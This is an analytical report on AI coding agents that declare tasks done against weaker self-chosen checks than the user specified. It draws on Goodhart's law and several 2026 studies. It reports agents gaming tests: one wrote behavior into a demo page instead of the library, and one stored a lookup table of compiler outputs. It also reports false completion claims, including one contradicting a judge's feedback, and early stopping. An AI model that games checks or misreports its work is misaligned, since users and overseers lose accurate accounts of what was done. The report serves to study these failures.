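# When an AI agent finishes against a weaker goal than the user set, and how checking against the original specification helps

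## The request, the written specification and the agent's own idea of done

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, edit files or search the web, and it sees the results before choosing its next step. A user gives it a task and it works alone, sometimes for hours. In most systems, the model itself decides when to stop. This report is about one way that decision goes wrong, in which the agent works towards a weaker goal than the user set, fully meets that goal, and reports that the job is done.

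*Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026), a paper about running agents with nobody watching, describes a small task: writing a function that joins a file name to a folder and refuses unsafe paths. The request listed five kinds to reject: paths containing "..", which can lead out of the folder; absolute paths, which start from the top of the disk; symlinks, which are files that point to other files elsewhere; Windows drive letters; and NUL bytes, invisible characters that some software reads as the end of the text. Rejecting absolute paths matters because Python's ordinary joining function silently drops the folder when the file name is an absolute path, so a stranger who asks for "/etc/passwd" gets the path to the system's list of user accounts.

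Before writing any code, the agent turned the request into a plan with checks. It reduced the five rejections to a single check that the function raises an error, which one line of code was enough to satisfy. The agent reported success, but the function failed a separate test that the agent had never seen.

The planning model was weak and cheap, and two stronger models given the same task wrote correct functions. Deng's main text presents the path function as one of three failures, but the appendices name three other tasks. The pattern holds whichever list is right, because the failures in the appendices look the same or worse. In one of them, the model was asked for a function that evaluates arithmetic and rejects malicious input. It planned and wrote a function that adds two integers, passed its own checks and finished.

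### How an agent runs and how it stops

A language model on its own only produces text. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines an agent as the model plus everything around it that lets it act. Most of that "everything" is the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and memory, carries out the actions it asks for, and decides when the run ends. (Hugging Face keeps the word for the loop alone and calls the instructions and tool descriptions scaffolding. Anthropic, in an engineering post on evaluating agents, treats the two words as synonyms, and the wider sense is the handier one.)

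*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's message, its own standing instructions and a list of tools, and sends it to the model. The model either replies to the user or requests a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. The harness runs any tool the model requests, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop ends when the model replies without requesting a tool.

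Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows one request, to fix the failing tests in a file, through four rounds. The model first runs the tests and sees three failures. It then reads two files. In the third round, it edits one of them and runs the tests again, and all three pass. Finally, it reports that they pass, and the run ends. Unlike most requests, this one came with its own test of completion.

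A run ends when the model replies without calling a tool. Bolin notes that the reply may be an answer or a question to the user, and the harness returns control to the user either way. The basic loop has no step that compares the result with the request. GitHub's *The agent loop*, the documentation for its Copilot command-line agent, distinguishes a signal that fires whenever the loop stops, for any reason, from one that appears only if the model declares that it considers the task fulfilled. Both depend on the model's choice, and GitHub adds that the harness makes no hidden calls to check completion.

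When the Copilot agent runs unattended and stops without declaring completion, the harness automatically sends a message that includes the line "You aren't done until you have fully completed the task." This is sensible and probably catches agents that planned the work but didn't do it, but it leaves the model to judge what "fully" covers.

Anthropic's toolkit labels a run "success" when the model finishes normally, and gives it an error label if it hits a limit on rounds or spending (there is no limit unless the developer sets one). The label records how the loop ended, not whether the work was correct, so a run that produced the defective path function would also be labeled "success".

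### Why the request can drop out of view

A model can work only from the text in its context window, which holds a limited amount and has to include the model's own reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. Developers measure it in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Anthropic's newer models have windows of a million tokens and its other models 200,000. The request, the tool descriptions, every message, every file the agent opens and every line of output from every command count towards that limit. An agent can make hundreds of tool calls on one request and use the window up. Accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, which Anthropic calls context rot, so problems can start well before it is full.

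Harnesses usually handle long runs with compaction. When the text passes a certain length, the harness replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary, and the model continues from there. Codex once did this only when the user typed a command, but now does it automatically.

Anthropic warns that when a conversation is summarized, specific instructions from early on may be lost, and the user's request usually comes near the start. It therefore advises developers to keep lasting rules in a project file, which the harness includes each time it queries the model. Its sample instructions for the summary list the task objective and acceptance criteria first among the things to keep. Other harnesses clear the context window and start a new session from notes left by the last one, as Anthropic describes in a post on harness design for long runs. In both cases, the agent goes on to work from a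 restatement of the user's request unless the harness supplies the original again.

### Four things that can differ

The path function makes it possible to pull apart four things that people tend to lump together as "the task".

The *original goal* is what the user wants done, whether or not they wrote all of it down. Here, the user presumably wants to prevent strangers from reaching any file outside the folder, while ordinary file names still work.

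The *specification* is the request as written and any documents it refers to. It consists of requirements, which are conditions the agent can meet or miss individually. For example, rejecting symlinks and rejecting drive letters are separate requirements.

The *completion target* is the condition the agent uses in practice to decide that it is done. The term doesn't imply that the model holds a firm belief about what "done" means. In Deng's system the target is written down, because the plan has to attach a check to every step. In a plain loop it often isn't, so an observer has to infer it from what the model did just before it stopped, such as which tests it ran or which items it ticked off a to-do list.

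The last of these is the *state of the finished work*, meaning what exists when the run ends. In an example from Anthropic's post on evaluating agents, a flight-booking agent may end by telling the customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

Each of these can part from the one before it.

The specification differs from the goal when the user writes down less than they want, or something different. A list of five rejections doesn't cover a sixth way out of the folder that the user never thought of. If the list contains only rejections, a function that refuses every path also satisfies it, though that function is safe but useless. Checking the work against the list won't reveal either problem, because both come from what the list leaves out.

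An agent's completion target is weaker than the specification if finished work can meet the target and still miss a requirement. Suppose the agent's only check tries a path with ".." in it and looks for an error. A function that rejects ".." but accepts the other four kinds of path it should reject will pass, even though it meets only one of the five requirements. The definition also covers targets that check for the wrong thing. In another of Deng's failures, the request was for a program called hello.py with a test beside it, but the agent's plan was to check for a file called hellopy.py and no test.

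An agent or its harness may claim completion although the target isn't met, often without anyone having checked. Deng ran the path task again with the same weak model inside a simpler harness, which counted any run that exited without an error as done. The run left no code file, but the harness recorded a success. Deng fairly attributes this to the harness and doesn't count it as a claim by the agent. In a larger comparison, a faulty setting kept the model from running, and the harness marked those tasks done as well. Deng noticed only because a failure rate of 100% looked too uniform to be real.

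The last two gaps need different repairs. If nobody ran the check, the repair is to run it. That doesn't help with the path function, where the agent ran the wrong check and it passed.

### False completion and premature stopping

A *false completion* is a claim that the task is done when the specification is not met. *Premature stopping* is ending the work or handing it back before the specification is met, without claiming that the task is done.

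Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, give both terms an exact form for one kind of task, in which the user asks for a certain number N of items, such as 50 files from a code repository that fit a description. An outside program, the verifier V, returns 1 for a valid item and 0 for an invalid one. If D is the set of distinct items the agent has submitted so far, its verified progress is

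n = |{x ∈ D : V(x) = 1}|

or, in words, the number of different items that the verifier accepts. The task is complete when n reaches N and not before. If the agent's final message claims completion while n is below N, that is a false completion. If the agent ends without such a claim, or turns to the user with a question, while n is below N, that is premature stopping.

Suppose an agent has to find 50 files and submits 50 valid entries, but eight are repeats, so it has found only 42 different files (n = 42). If it reports "I have found all 50", that is a false completion, and Cai and colleagues would also record an error of 8 in 50, or 0.16, in the reported count. If it asks "I have 42 so far, shall I go on?", that is premature stopping.

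The example also shows that the user can't tell from the final message why the work fell short. The agent may have been counting submissions, a weaker target than the specification, which asked for different files. Or it may have had the right target and lost track while counting different files. To tell which happened, somebody has to find out what the agent was counting.

Treating a question to the user as a failure is harsh, but it suits the tasks that Cai and colleagues built, where the number and the test of validity are fixed in advance and the agent has nothing to ask about. When a request is vague, asking can be the best thing an agent does.

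Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports a case of premature stopping in ordinary use: Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the company has since deprecated, ended tasks early as it neared the limit of its context window. Engineers called this "context anxiety" and changed the harness to work around it, though Anthropic cites it as an example of an assumption about models that can go stale as they improve. If an agent stops early in this way but says it is done, that counts as a false completion instead. When an agent admits that it stopped early, someone can finish the job, but a false completion gives the user no reason to check.

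Neither definition mentions intent. A false completion can be a lie, if a model reports a result that its own records contradict, but the path function is not such a case. Deng writes that the agent "honestly satisfied" the checks in its plan. He classifies such failures as plan defects, separate from the ordinary kind in which the code is wrong and the system claims to be done anyway. The agent had done everything it planned, so its report was true of the completion target, but it was false of the specification, and no step in the run had compared the two. A reader would find no sign of deceit in the log but could easily see the missing requirements by comparing the plan with the request.

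## In what sense this is Goodhart's law

In a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". For example, the money supply may have tracked inflation for years, but if a government starts to target it, banks and borrowers change their behavior and that relationship may break down. The best-known version is broader and comes from a 1997 paper on British universities by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

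It isn't obvious that Goodhart's law explains anything about the path function that "the agent wrote a bad checklist" doesn't. The case resembles Goodhart's law because the agent took one check as its measure of a safe function and worked towards it, and the check turned out to be a poor measure. But Goodhart was writing about measures that had been good until people used them as targets, and the agent's check was poor from the start.

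### Four variants, tried on the path function

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, speak of a Goodhart effect when optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for a goal, such as a set of tests. In their notation, G(s) is how well a state of affairs s serves the true goal, and M(s) is its score on the proxy. A "regulator" who can't act on G directly accepts every state with

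M(s) ≥ c

for some threshold c. A completion target works the same way. The state s is the finished work, M counts the checks it passes, c is the full number of checks, and the agent accepts anything that gets there.

The *regressional* variant requires only an imperfect proxy. If M is G plus random noise, then selecting states with a high M partly selects for noise, and G will usually be lower than M suggested. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. The path function fits loosely, because a function that raises an error on a bad path is probably safer than one that doesn't, though less safe than passing the check suggests. But this is true of every imperfect check, whether or not anyone was aiming at it. A blog post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that this variant doesn't seem to be what the original law was about, and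 that any definition that includes it is very broad. Manheim and Garrabrant concede in a footnote that their categories don't match the original discussion.

In the *extremal* variant, the proxy tracks the goal under ordinary conditions and optimization pushes things into extraordinary ones. Wind gauges may read low once the wind exceeds what their makers designed them for, so the readings stop predicting damage just when the damage is worst. One line of code that raises an error is hardly an extreme of anything. (A defender could reply that programmers who make a function raise this error have usually thought about the different kinds of bad path, and that the shortest code that triggers the error falls outside that ordinary population. It's a stretch.)

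The closest match is the *causal* variant, in which someone acts on the measure itself. A teacher who changes students' grades raises the measure without teaching them anything. A careful function raises errors because it recognizes dangerous paths, so an error is worth checking for. The agent worked directly on producing the error, and one line was enough to do that, however the function handled the other kinds of path. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute such failures to a mistaken understanding of causes or a simple lack of foresight, so the match doesn't require the agent to be cunning.

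The *adversarial* variant requires a second party with its own goals. In the usual example, which may be a legend, the British in colonial India paid a reward for dead cobras, and people began breeding them. Classifying the path function as adversarial would require evidence that the model had goals that differed from the user's, and Deng reports none.

### The agent chose the measure it pursued

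In most discussions of Goodhart's law in AI, a designer picks the measure and a system pursues it. Here the agent does both. In three of Manheim and Garrabrant's variants, a single regulator also picks the measure and acts on it, but that regulator owns the goal too. In the path task, the goal belonged to the user, who had no part in choosing the check.

The agent made up the measure for this task minutes earlier, so there is no long-standing regularity to collapse. An agent that sets its own measure can also set an easy one, with or without meaning to. Governments do this too. During the COVID pandemic, the British government set a target of 100,000 tests a day, and the target shifted from tests carried out to the capacity for carrying them out.

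On the other hand, a self-chosen measure ought to be easier to repair than one supplied by people. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), a report on agents that run research experiments, describes an agent that had to sort items into a hierarchy of clusters and was given a metric for how coherent the clusters were. The agent found that making more and finer clusters always raised its score, and it continued until the deep levels held single items and the hierarchy was unusable. The developers had to cap the number of levels and add another metric. They attributed the problem to the agent treating the metric "as ground truth, not as a design choice". A completion target is a design choice that the agent itself made while it had access to the user's request. The agent could improve the target at any time, but the plain loop has no step for doing so.

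### The argument, premise by premise

The case for a Goodhart-like problem runs as follows.

1. An agent can meet its completion target without meeting the specification.
2. The agent stops when it meets the target.
3. Until then, its effort goes into what the target covers.

So when the agent claims to be done, the claim is weak evidence about any requirement that the target leaves out.

The easiest claim to support is that meeting the target doesn't guarantee meeting the specification. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) had agents write a full test suite from a plain-language specification, then ran each suite on mutants, which are copies of a correct program with a fault planted in each. A good suite should fail every mutant, and the benchmark's own reference suite does. The best of six recent models caught 55% of the mutants, and four of the six caught fewer than 40%. On average, the correct program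 passed 88% of the agents' tests, so the agents hadn't misread the specifications. Their suites were often too small and missed the combinations of inputs that would have exposed a broken requirement. An agent that used such a suite as its completion target could finish with many faults remaining.

However, in the same study, the programs that the agents wrote from those specifications passed up to 93% of the reference tests. Their code was better than their tests, so an agent with a weak target can still do good work. A target's omissions matter less the more often the agent gets the omitted parts right anyway.

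Agents often keep working after their own tests pass, so it is too simple to say that an agent stops when it meets the target. *Done, But Still Working* (2026) examines when they should stop. The study took 893 runs of Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, found the first point in each at which one of the agent's test runs passed, and checked the code at that point against tests the agent hadn't seen. In about half of the runs, the agent had run the file or module that held the hidden tests, and its fix passed them 72% of the time. The figure was 60% where the agent had run other tests from the project, and also where it had run only a script of its own, although few runs fell into that last group.

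With one simple harness, 25–34% of the runs that passed a self-test did so on code that was still wrong, but only 2–6% later reached correct code. So the premise holds in a weaker form: at least for this kind of task, the agent's work after meeting its target seldom fixes errors that the target didn't catch.

The remaining premise is about effort, and the best evidence for it comes from *Building to the Test* by Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026). They gave agents a working data table written in React, a toolkit for building web pages, and asked them to rebuild it as a reusable library for Angular, a rival toolkit. They scored the results on 222 tests of the table's behavior. They ran GitHub's Copilot command-line agent 18 times, half with Claude Opus 4.7 and half with GPT-5.5. In six runs the agent had no access to the 222 tests and had to decide for itself how to check its work. In the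 other twelve it could run the tests as often as it liked and see the names of those that failed, but not the test code.

The agents without the tests wrote small tests of their own, which didn't exercise the interactive behavior that a user of the table would notice. All six delivered a real library, but each passed only between 148 and 189 of the 222 tests. One agent considered testing in a browser but decided against it because "the unit tests cover the logic".

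When the tests were available, eleven of the twelve agents used them, and all eleven scored 221 or 222. The tests ran against a demonstration page that was meant to use the library, but in seven of those eleven runs the agent had written at least part of the behavior directly into the page. The matching library code was either missing or unused. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling the library code. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code switched off, while the same change to a properly connected library made 12 of them fail. One agent wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". Another reported that the component was finished, but had delivered a single 1,758-line file with no library.

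The written task asked for reusable building blocks in every run, and six of the twelve agents with access to the tests were also told to treat them as "a development aid, not as the goal". People supplied the tests, but the agents made passing them the definition of done without being told to, so the experiment falls somewhere between a supplied target and a self-chosen one. It covered only one task and two models, so the proportions don't mean much, but the direction of the result is what the premise predicts.

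### Is a forgotten requirement just a mistake?

A skeptic could accept all three premises and still call this an error rather than Goodhart's law. A planner that turns five rejections into one check has made the same kind of slip as someone who leaves milk off a shopping list and comes home without it. Hardly any optimization took place, so the failure didn't come from optimization.

The skeptic is right about part of it, and a made-up example shows which part. Say a request has ten requirements and the agent's target covers six of them. The agent revises its work until all six pass, and the checks are accurate, so those six are certain. The target is blind to the other four. Suppose the agent meets each of those with probability 0.8 and that they are independent, meaning that getting one right makes another neither more nor less likely. The chance that a claim of "done" is true is then

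0.8⁴ = 0.41

so 59% of such claims are false. That loss comes from omission alone. Working on the six did no harm to the other four, which have the same 0.8 chance they would have had without any target.

Now suppose that working on the six does harm them. The agent spends its time and context on the checks, or takes shortcuts that please the checks and break something else, and the chance for each of the other four falls to 0.6. Then

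0.6⁴ = 0.13

and only 13% of the claims are true. The further drop from 41% to 13% is Goodhart pressure, because pursuing the measure has weakened the link between the measure and the goal.

A useful further case is an agent with no target, which attempts everything once and meets each of the ten with probability 0.8.

| Case | Chance that all ten are right | Average number right |
|---|---|---|
| No target, one attempt | 11% | 8.0 |
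| Target covers six, the other four unaffected | 41% | 9.2 |
| Target covers six, the other four suffer | 13% | 8.4 |

An incomplete target is much better than none if it doesn't affect the other requirements. Under pressure, it loses almost all of that advantage. With these numbers, it is no better than having no target when each of the four other requirements has about a 0.57 probability of being met. False completions are easy to miss because, on average, most of the work in every row is fine.

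These figures depend heavily on the requirements being independent. In real tasks, requirements tend to be met or missed together, since a careless run may miss all four and a careful one may meet them all. If each requirement has a 0.8 chance of being met, the share of "done" claims that are true could be anywhere from 20% to 80%, depending on how the failures cluster. With a chance of 0.6 each, it could be anywhere from 0% to 60%. Because those ranges overlap, that share alone can't distinguish omission from pressure. Researchers can distinguish them by running the same task with and without the target and comparing how often the agent meets the requirements that the target leaves out.

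Ma and colleagues come close to doing this. All six runs without the test suite delivered a genuine library, but only four of the eleven runs with it kept all the audited parts of the table in the library. Those four were all by Claude, but no Claude run with the test suite included a package file for publishing the library or tests written by the agent. Forgetting can't explain this, because the same model included both in every run where it had no test suite to aim at.

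The path function has no such comparison, because the weak model's run in a simpler harness left no code file. We therefore don't know whether the model would have handled symlinks if it had never written a plan. It is fair to call the failure an omission that Goodhart pressure may have contributed to, though this is unproven.

### What a proof about incomplete objectives does and doesn't cover

A well-known theorem deals with objectives that leave things out, though it may not settle the matter here. It comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which models a world with L attributes that a person cares about. The person's utility U rises with each attribute. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible, and C also rises with each attribute, so more of one attribute leaves less room for the others. The person gives a robot a proxy objective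 that includes only J < L of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase that proxy.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every attribute the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible value. If one of those attributes were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed room to raise an attribute the proxy counts, and get a better score, so the process wouldn't have settled.

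That needn't be a disaster if the lowest value is tolerable. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which it is disastrous. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable (formally, the set of possible states with utility at least u is compact for every u). The theorem guarantees that optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually drives utility below any given level, but only if this condition holds and an attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough.

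Neither theorem covers an agent that stops early, because both assume that the robot keeps improving its proxy forever or until nothing is left to gain. In the paper's example of a system that ranks content by advertising revenue and engagement, true utility rises for a while, then levels off and falls. An agent that stops when its checks pass might stop while true utility is still rising. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell let the person switch the robot off, harm is no longer guaranteed.

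Stopping isn't enough for safety either, because a robot could give up a great deal of something the proxy leaves out for a tiny gain on the proxy. In that worst case, the person would have to switch it off immediately to be safe. A third theorem shows that small improvements on the proxy are real improvements if the robot wastes nothing and the proxy covers the attributes where a unit of resources currently does the person the most good. The theorem was not built for checklists, but it suggests that an agent writing its own should cover the requirements that matter most and not keep optimizing for them for long.

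The assumption that requirements compete for shared room is also doubtful here. For example, rejecting ".." in a path doesn't make it harder to reject symlinks, and one function can do both. In most software tasks, requirements compete for the agent's time and attention during the work but not in the finished product, so the agent is more likely to neglect an omitted requirement than to actively damage it. The reasoning behind the first theorem still applies: if the target doesn't count something, nothing in the target stops the agent from sacrificing it.

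Later theory deals more directly with how far to optimize a measure. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure too far doesn't help the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. Which form applies depends on how often the goal and the measure differ by a very large amount. If such differences are common enough, they account for most of the highest scores. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that the strong form is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, that nobody can find in advance the point where further optimization starts to do harm, and that optimization therefore needs a principled limit. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) shows that a capable enough agent maximizing an imperfect proxy causes catastrophe unless people have specified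 the proxy in astronomical detail, but that for an agent with sufficiently limited abilities, there is always some proxy that improves on the present state of things.

A completion target also limits optimization, though by accident. An agent that stops when its checks pass doesn't push its measure to extremes, and it typically fails by doing too little. But passing the checks can take one line of code or a hundred rounds of revision, and over a hundred rounds the agent can put a lot of optimization pressure on the checks.

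### SpecBench: what long work towards visible tests leaves undone

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 30 programming tasks, from a parser for the JSON data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference version) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000). Each task came with a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent could see and run the visible tests, which check one feature at a time, but not the held-out tests, which combine the same features. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test may combine all three in one query. The specification already requires the combinations, and the reference program passes both sets.

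The measure is the gap between the two pass rates,

Δ = s_val − s_test

where s_val is the share of visible tests that the program passes and s_test the share of held-out tests. A program that passes all the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones has a gap of 65 percentage points.

Over about 2,000 runs with three coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and the open-source OpenCode), scores on the visible tests were almost always close to perfect, but held-out scores varied widely. For every tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, the 90th-percentile gap between the two scores, a measure of the bad cases, rose by about 27 points (28 in the paper's abstract). The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. Program length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² of 0.21). Some short tasks were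 deceptively hard, and some long ones divided neatly into parts.

Stronger models had smaller gaps, but every model had one. Weak and strong models had about the same visible scores, so those scores alone didn't reveal the difference. Newer models have since been released and may do better.

Longer search didn't reliably help. In these runs, an outer program kept asking the agent for new or revised versions, and Zhao and colleagues tracked the gap at every step. The typical gap never vanished, and the bad cases often grew worse as the search continued. The trend was steeper in an earlier version of the study, on code for graphics processors, where the gap between success on the measured task and success in realistic use grew from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100.

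The most extreme case involved a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a machine can run. One agent ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table and looked up the answers. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. Earlier in the same search, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search procedure kept the lookup table because its visible score was higher. This is a clear case of the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, because a program that passes 97% of the visible tests would ordinarily be a compiler.

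Such exploits were rare. Far more often, the agents built each feature separately, and the features worked alone but failed in combination. Adding tests that combined features to the visible set cut the gap on one database task from 35 points to 9, but the gap widened by 25 points on the C compiler task and barely changed on several others.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written outside the benchmark, under human supervision. Its developers had worked towards a standard suite of more than 900 C programs, all of them valid. The compiler passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the difference came from programs that it accepted but should have rejected, such as one that defines the same variable twice. This is the same failure as in the path function, but in a program of 186,000 lines. It looks more like the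 result of omission than of pressure, because the suite never tested whether the compiler rejected invalid programs.

A positive gap shows that the visible score overstates how well the program meets the specification, but not why. The paper calls it a "reward hacking gap" and treats any positive value as a sign that the agent gamed its tests, which is too strong. Combined features are harder to get right than single ones, so an honest programmer of modest skill would produce a gap too. The mixed results from adding tests suggest that some combinations were beyond the agents' ability.

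SpecBench differs from the case in this report in two more ways. People supplied the visible tests, and the search budget, rather than the agent's judgment, usually determined when work ended. SpecBench therefore can't show how often agents set themselves weak targets or falsely claim to be done. Three findings still apply here. An agent can pass a check for every separate feature and still fall far short of the specification, the gap tends to grow with the size of the task, and more work towards the same checks doesn't reliably close it. These findings don't depend on who wrote the checks, and the results from *TestSuiteBench* suggest that an agent's own checks would leave out more.

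### Four neighboring failures

*Reward hacking* means raising a score, usually one set by someone else, at the expense of what it is meant to measure. An agent that stops at its own incomplete checklist may have no outside score to raise. Ma and colleagues avoid the term even for their runs with tests, because they consider the tests legitimate and free of loopholes.

*Goal misgeneralization* is a training fault in which a model learns a goal that fits its training examples, then competently pursues the wrong thing in new situations. A model without this fault can still set a weak completion target in one run, and may set a better one in the next run on the same request.

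*Lack of ability* means that the agent can't meet the requirement even when someone points it out. The test is to point it out and let the agent try again. This would be worth doing with the path function, since the two stronger models got it right and the weak one may not have known how.

*Deception* requires the agent to claim something it has grounds to believe is false, in order to mislead. An agent can falsely report completion without deception, as in the path function example. Deng classifies false success as hallucination, the general term for confident model output without a basis in fact.

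## How an agent comes to finish against a weaker target

In the path task, the agent had a weak target before it wrote any code. In other runs, the agent starts with a sound target but drops requirements as it works. The final message reads much the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires following the run from the start to see where the agent dropped the requirements.

### Requirements lost in planning

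Deng traced his three early false completions to two faults in the weak model's plans. One, which he calls requirement compression, is the merging of several clauses of the request into one, as when five rejections became a single check for an error. The other is a corrupted name, as when hello.py became hellopy.py. The model changed file names in the same way in two other tasks, and the mistake recurred when Deng repeated the runs.

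A wrong file name is easy to notice because anyone who looks for hello.py won't find it. The agent missed the error because it looked for hellopy.py, which did exist. When a plan compresses the request, the loss is harder to spot because what remains usually works. One task asked for a function that removes duplicate web addresses and handles capital letters, trailing slashes and fragments (the part of an address after a # sign). The plan mentioned only removing duplicates. The agent wrote one line that removes exact repeats, and a user who tried it on a short list would see duplicates disappear.

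Deng later had a second model compare the weak model's plans with the requests, which revealed more changes. One plan covered the numbers 1 to 100 where the request specified 1 to 15. Another renamed the function safe_join to join_safe. A third, for a counter that several threads had to be able to use safely at once, left out the check for thread safety, and another plan was empty.

A weak model probably doesn't explain all of these failures. Deng also gave the seven tasks to the same model in a simpler harness with no planning step, and his tables show, though he doesn't dwell on it, that its code passed the held-out tests on six of them. With planning, its code passed on two, and the model falsely claimed completion on three and stopped without a claim on the other two. The six successes include all three tasks that the appendices name as plan failures. For example, the model wrote a proper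 function for removing duplicate addresses when it worked directly from the request. One run per task isn't much evidence, and it doesn't show whether the model could have written the path function, the one task where the simpler harness produced no file. Still, on these tasks the planning step seems to have caused the omissions, even if, as Deng argues, it also put them on record where an outsider can find them.

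The agent also still had the original request, because each step of Deng's system starts a new session that loads a saved file containing both the request and the plan. But the rule for moving on to the next step depended only on the plan's own check.

Planning can also enlarge the target. In one of Anthropic's harnesses for long coding runs, a planning model expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. It turned a one-sentence request for a retro game maker into a specification with 16 features. Without the planner, the coding agent started building straight away and produced an application with fewer features.

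The difference may come from the length of the request. A plan usually has more detail than a one-sentence request, so it adds detail, but it has less than a request with five careful clauses, so some of that detail is lost. If that is right, requirement compression is most likely to affect users who write precise requests.

### When evidence about a part stands in for the whole

While working, an agent mostly sees the results of small steps, such as a file saving, a test passing or a command finishing. When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code, and by convention zero means that nothing went wrong. A zero, or clean exit, shows only that the program ran to the end. Counting any clean exit as done can still look reliable while the work is easy. The simpler harness used this rule on Deng's four easiest tasks and was right every time, because the strong model he was using wrote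 correct code anyway.

An agent can finish with parts that look right but don't work together, as happened with Anthropic's game maker. An engineer gave the one-sentence request to a single agent with no planner and no separate evaluator. At first the result looked about right. It had a level editor, and characters appeared on the screen when he placed them. But they didn't respond to the controls, because the code that defined the characters had no working connection to the code that ran the game. The fault wasn't visible on any single screen and could be found only by playing a game. *SpecBench* measured the same pattern at scale, with features that worked alone but failed in combination.

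Evidence can also be out of date. *AgentSWE* (2026) had coding agents build and improve other agents, then compared their final reports with logs of their actions. Nine reports contradicted the logs, six of them from tasks that involved building a new agent. In four of those six, the agent vouched for code that had never run in its final form. When an agent tests its code, edits it and then reports the test result, that result is evidence about the version before the edit.

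The other two of the six are harder to excuse. In one, Qwen3.6, an open model from Alibaba, called its web-research agent complete and validated and said that all citations resolved. One round earlier, the judge had scored both development cases 5 and reported no matching citations. Evidence about the whole was available, and Qwen3.6's claim contradicted it.

In all nine contradicted reports, the agent claimed completion. In another 21, the agent admitted partial completion or failure, and none of these conflicted with the logs. On this evidence, a user can believe an agent that says it fell short. Nine is an undercount of false completions, because *AgentSWE* counted only reports that conflicted with the agent's own records or feedback. It left out reports in which the agent claimed success in good faith but its work failed the held-out tests.

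### Late in the run

Context anxiety is the tendency to wrap up early near the limit of the context window. Unlike forgetting, it can happen while the request is still in context. The model adds a second condition for stopping, to finish before it runs out of context, and acts on it before meeting the specification. The trigger is the model's estimate of its limit, which may be wrong.

Anthropic's engineers found the tendency to wrap up early so strong in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that compaction didn't stop it. Compaction shortens the history, but the same agent continues, so the tendency can persist. The engineers instead used resets, which start a fresh session from the old one's notes. Anthropic wrote in one post that the next model, Claude Opus 4.5, "largely removed" the behavior, and in another that the behavior was gone and the resets were no longer needed. Neither statement is a count of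 runs, but the engineers did drop the resets and let Opus 4.5 build whole applications in one continuous session, which they probably wouldn't have done if it kept stopping early.

Resets also carry a risk, because a fresh session has no memory of the project and has to work out from files and notes how far it has got. Suppose the specification lists 16 features, and earlier sessions built 12 and left notes about only those. The new session finds an application that runs, tests that pass and a history of steady progress. It can easily mistake the project for finished unless something it reads lists the four missing features. The evidence shows that work took place but gives little indication of how much there was to do. A task list drawn up from the specification helps, because unbuilt features stay on it. Anthropic's earlier harness had one, but any feature left off the list would stay invisible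 to every later session.

A user can also weaken the goal unintentionally by sending a message in the middle of a task. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of that model, OpenAI acknowledges that earlier models sometimes treated such a message as a new goal and lost track of the original request or its constraints. A user who interrupts a long job to ask for a different button color might then get the new color and a report that everything is done, while the rest of the job is unfinished. OpenAI claims that Astra handles these messages better.

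### How often agents stop short

None of these mechanisms shows how often agents finish against a weaker target. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long tasks, from repairing a pipeline that detects floods in satellite images to acting as outside counsel on four legal matters. In each 90-minute run, the agent saw a written instruction and could run some public checks, which covered file formats and a few simple examples. Most of the score came from hidden tests with harder inputs, such as missing values or cropped images.

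Every task breaks down into K graded parts. If r_k is the score for part k, between 0 and 1, and w_k is its weight, the reward for the run is

R = Σ w_k r_k / Σ w_k

and a run counts as solved when R is at least 0.95. Only 50 of the 782 runs got there. The best model, Grok 4.5, solved 13 of the 46 tasks.

Most of the failures were not decisions to stop. In 518 runs, the agent was still working when the time ran out. In 124, it ended the run itself with time left on the clock and the task unsolved, which is about 16% of all runs. (The paper counts 660 unsolved runs, 72 fewer than its other figures imply, so the shares are approximate.)

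Li and colleagues call an early exit with a reward of at least 0.75 a "false finish", and they found 14. In one, Kimi K2.7 Code stopped at a reward of 0.92 on a task to speed up a database. They take these runs as a sign that agents systematically overestimate how complete their work is.

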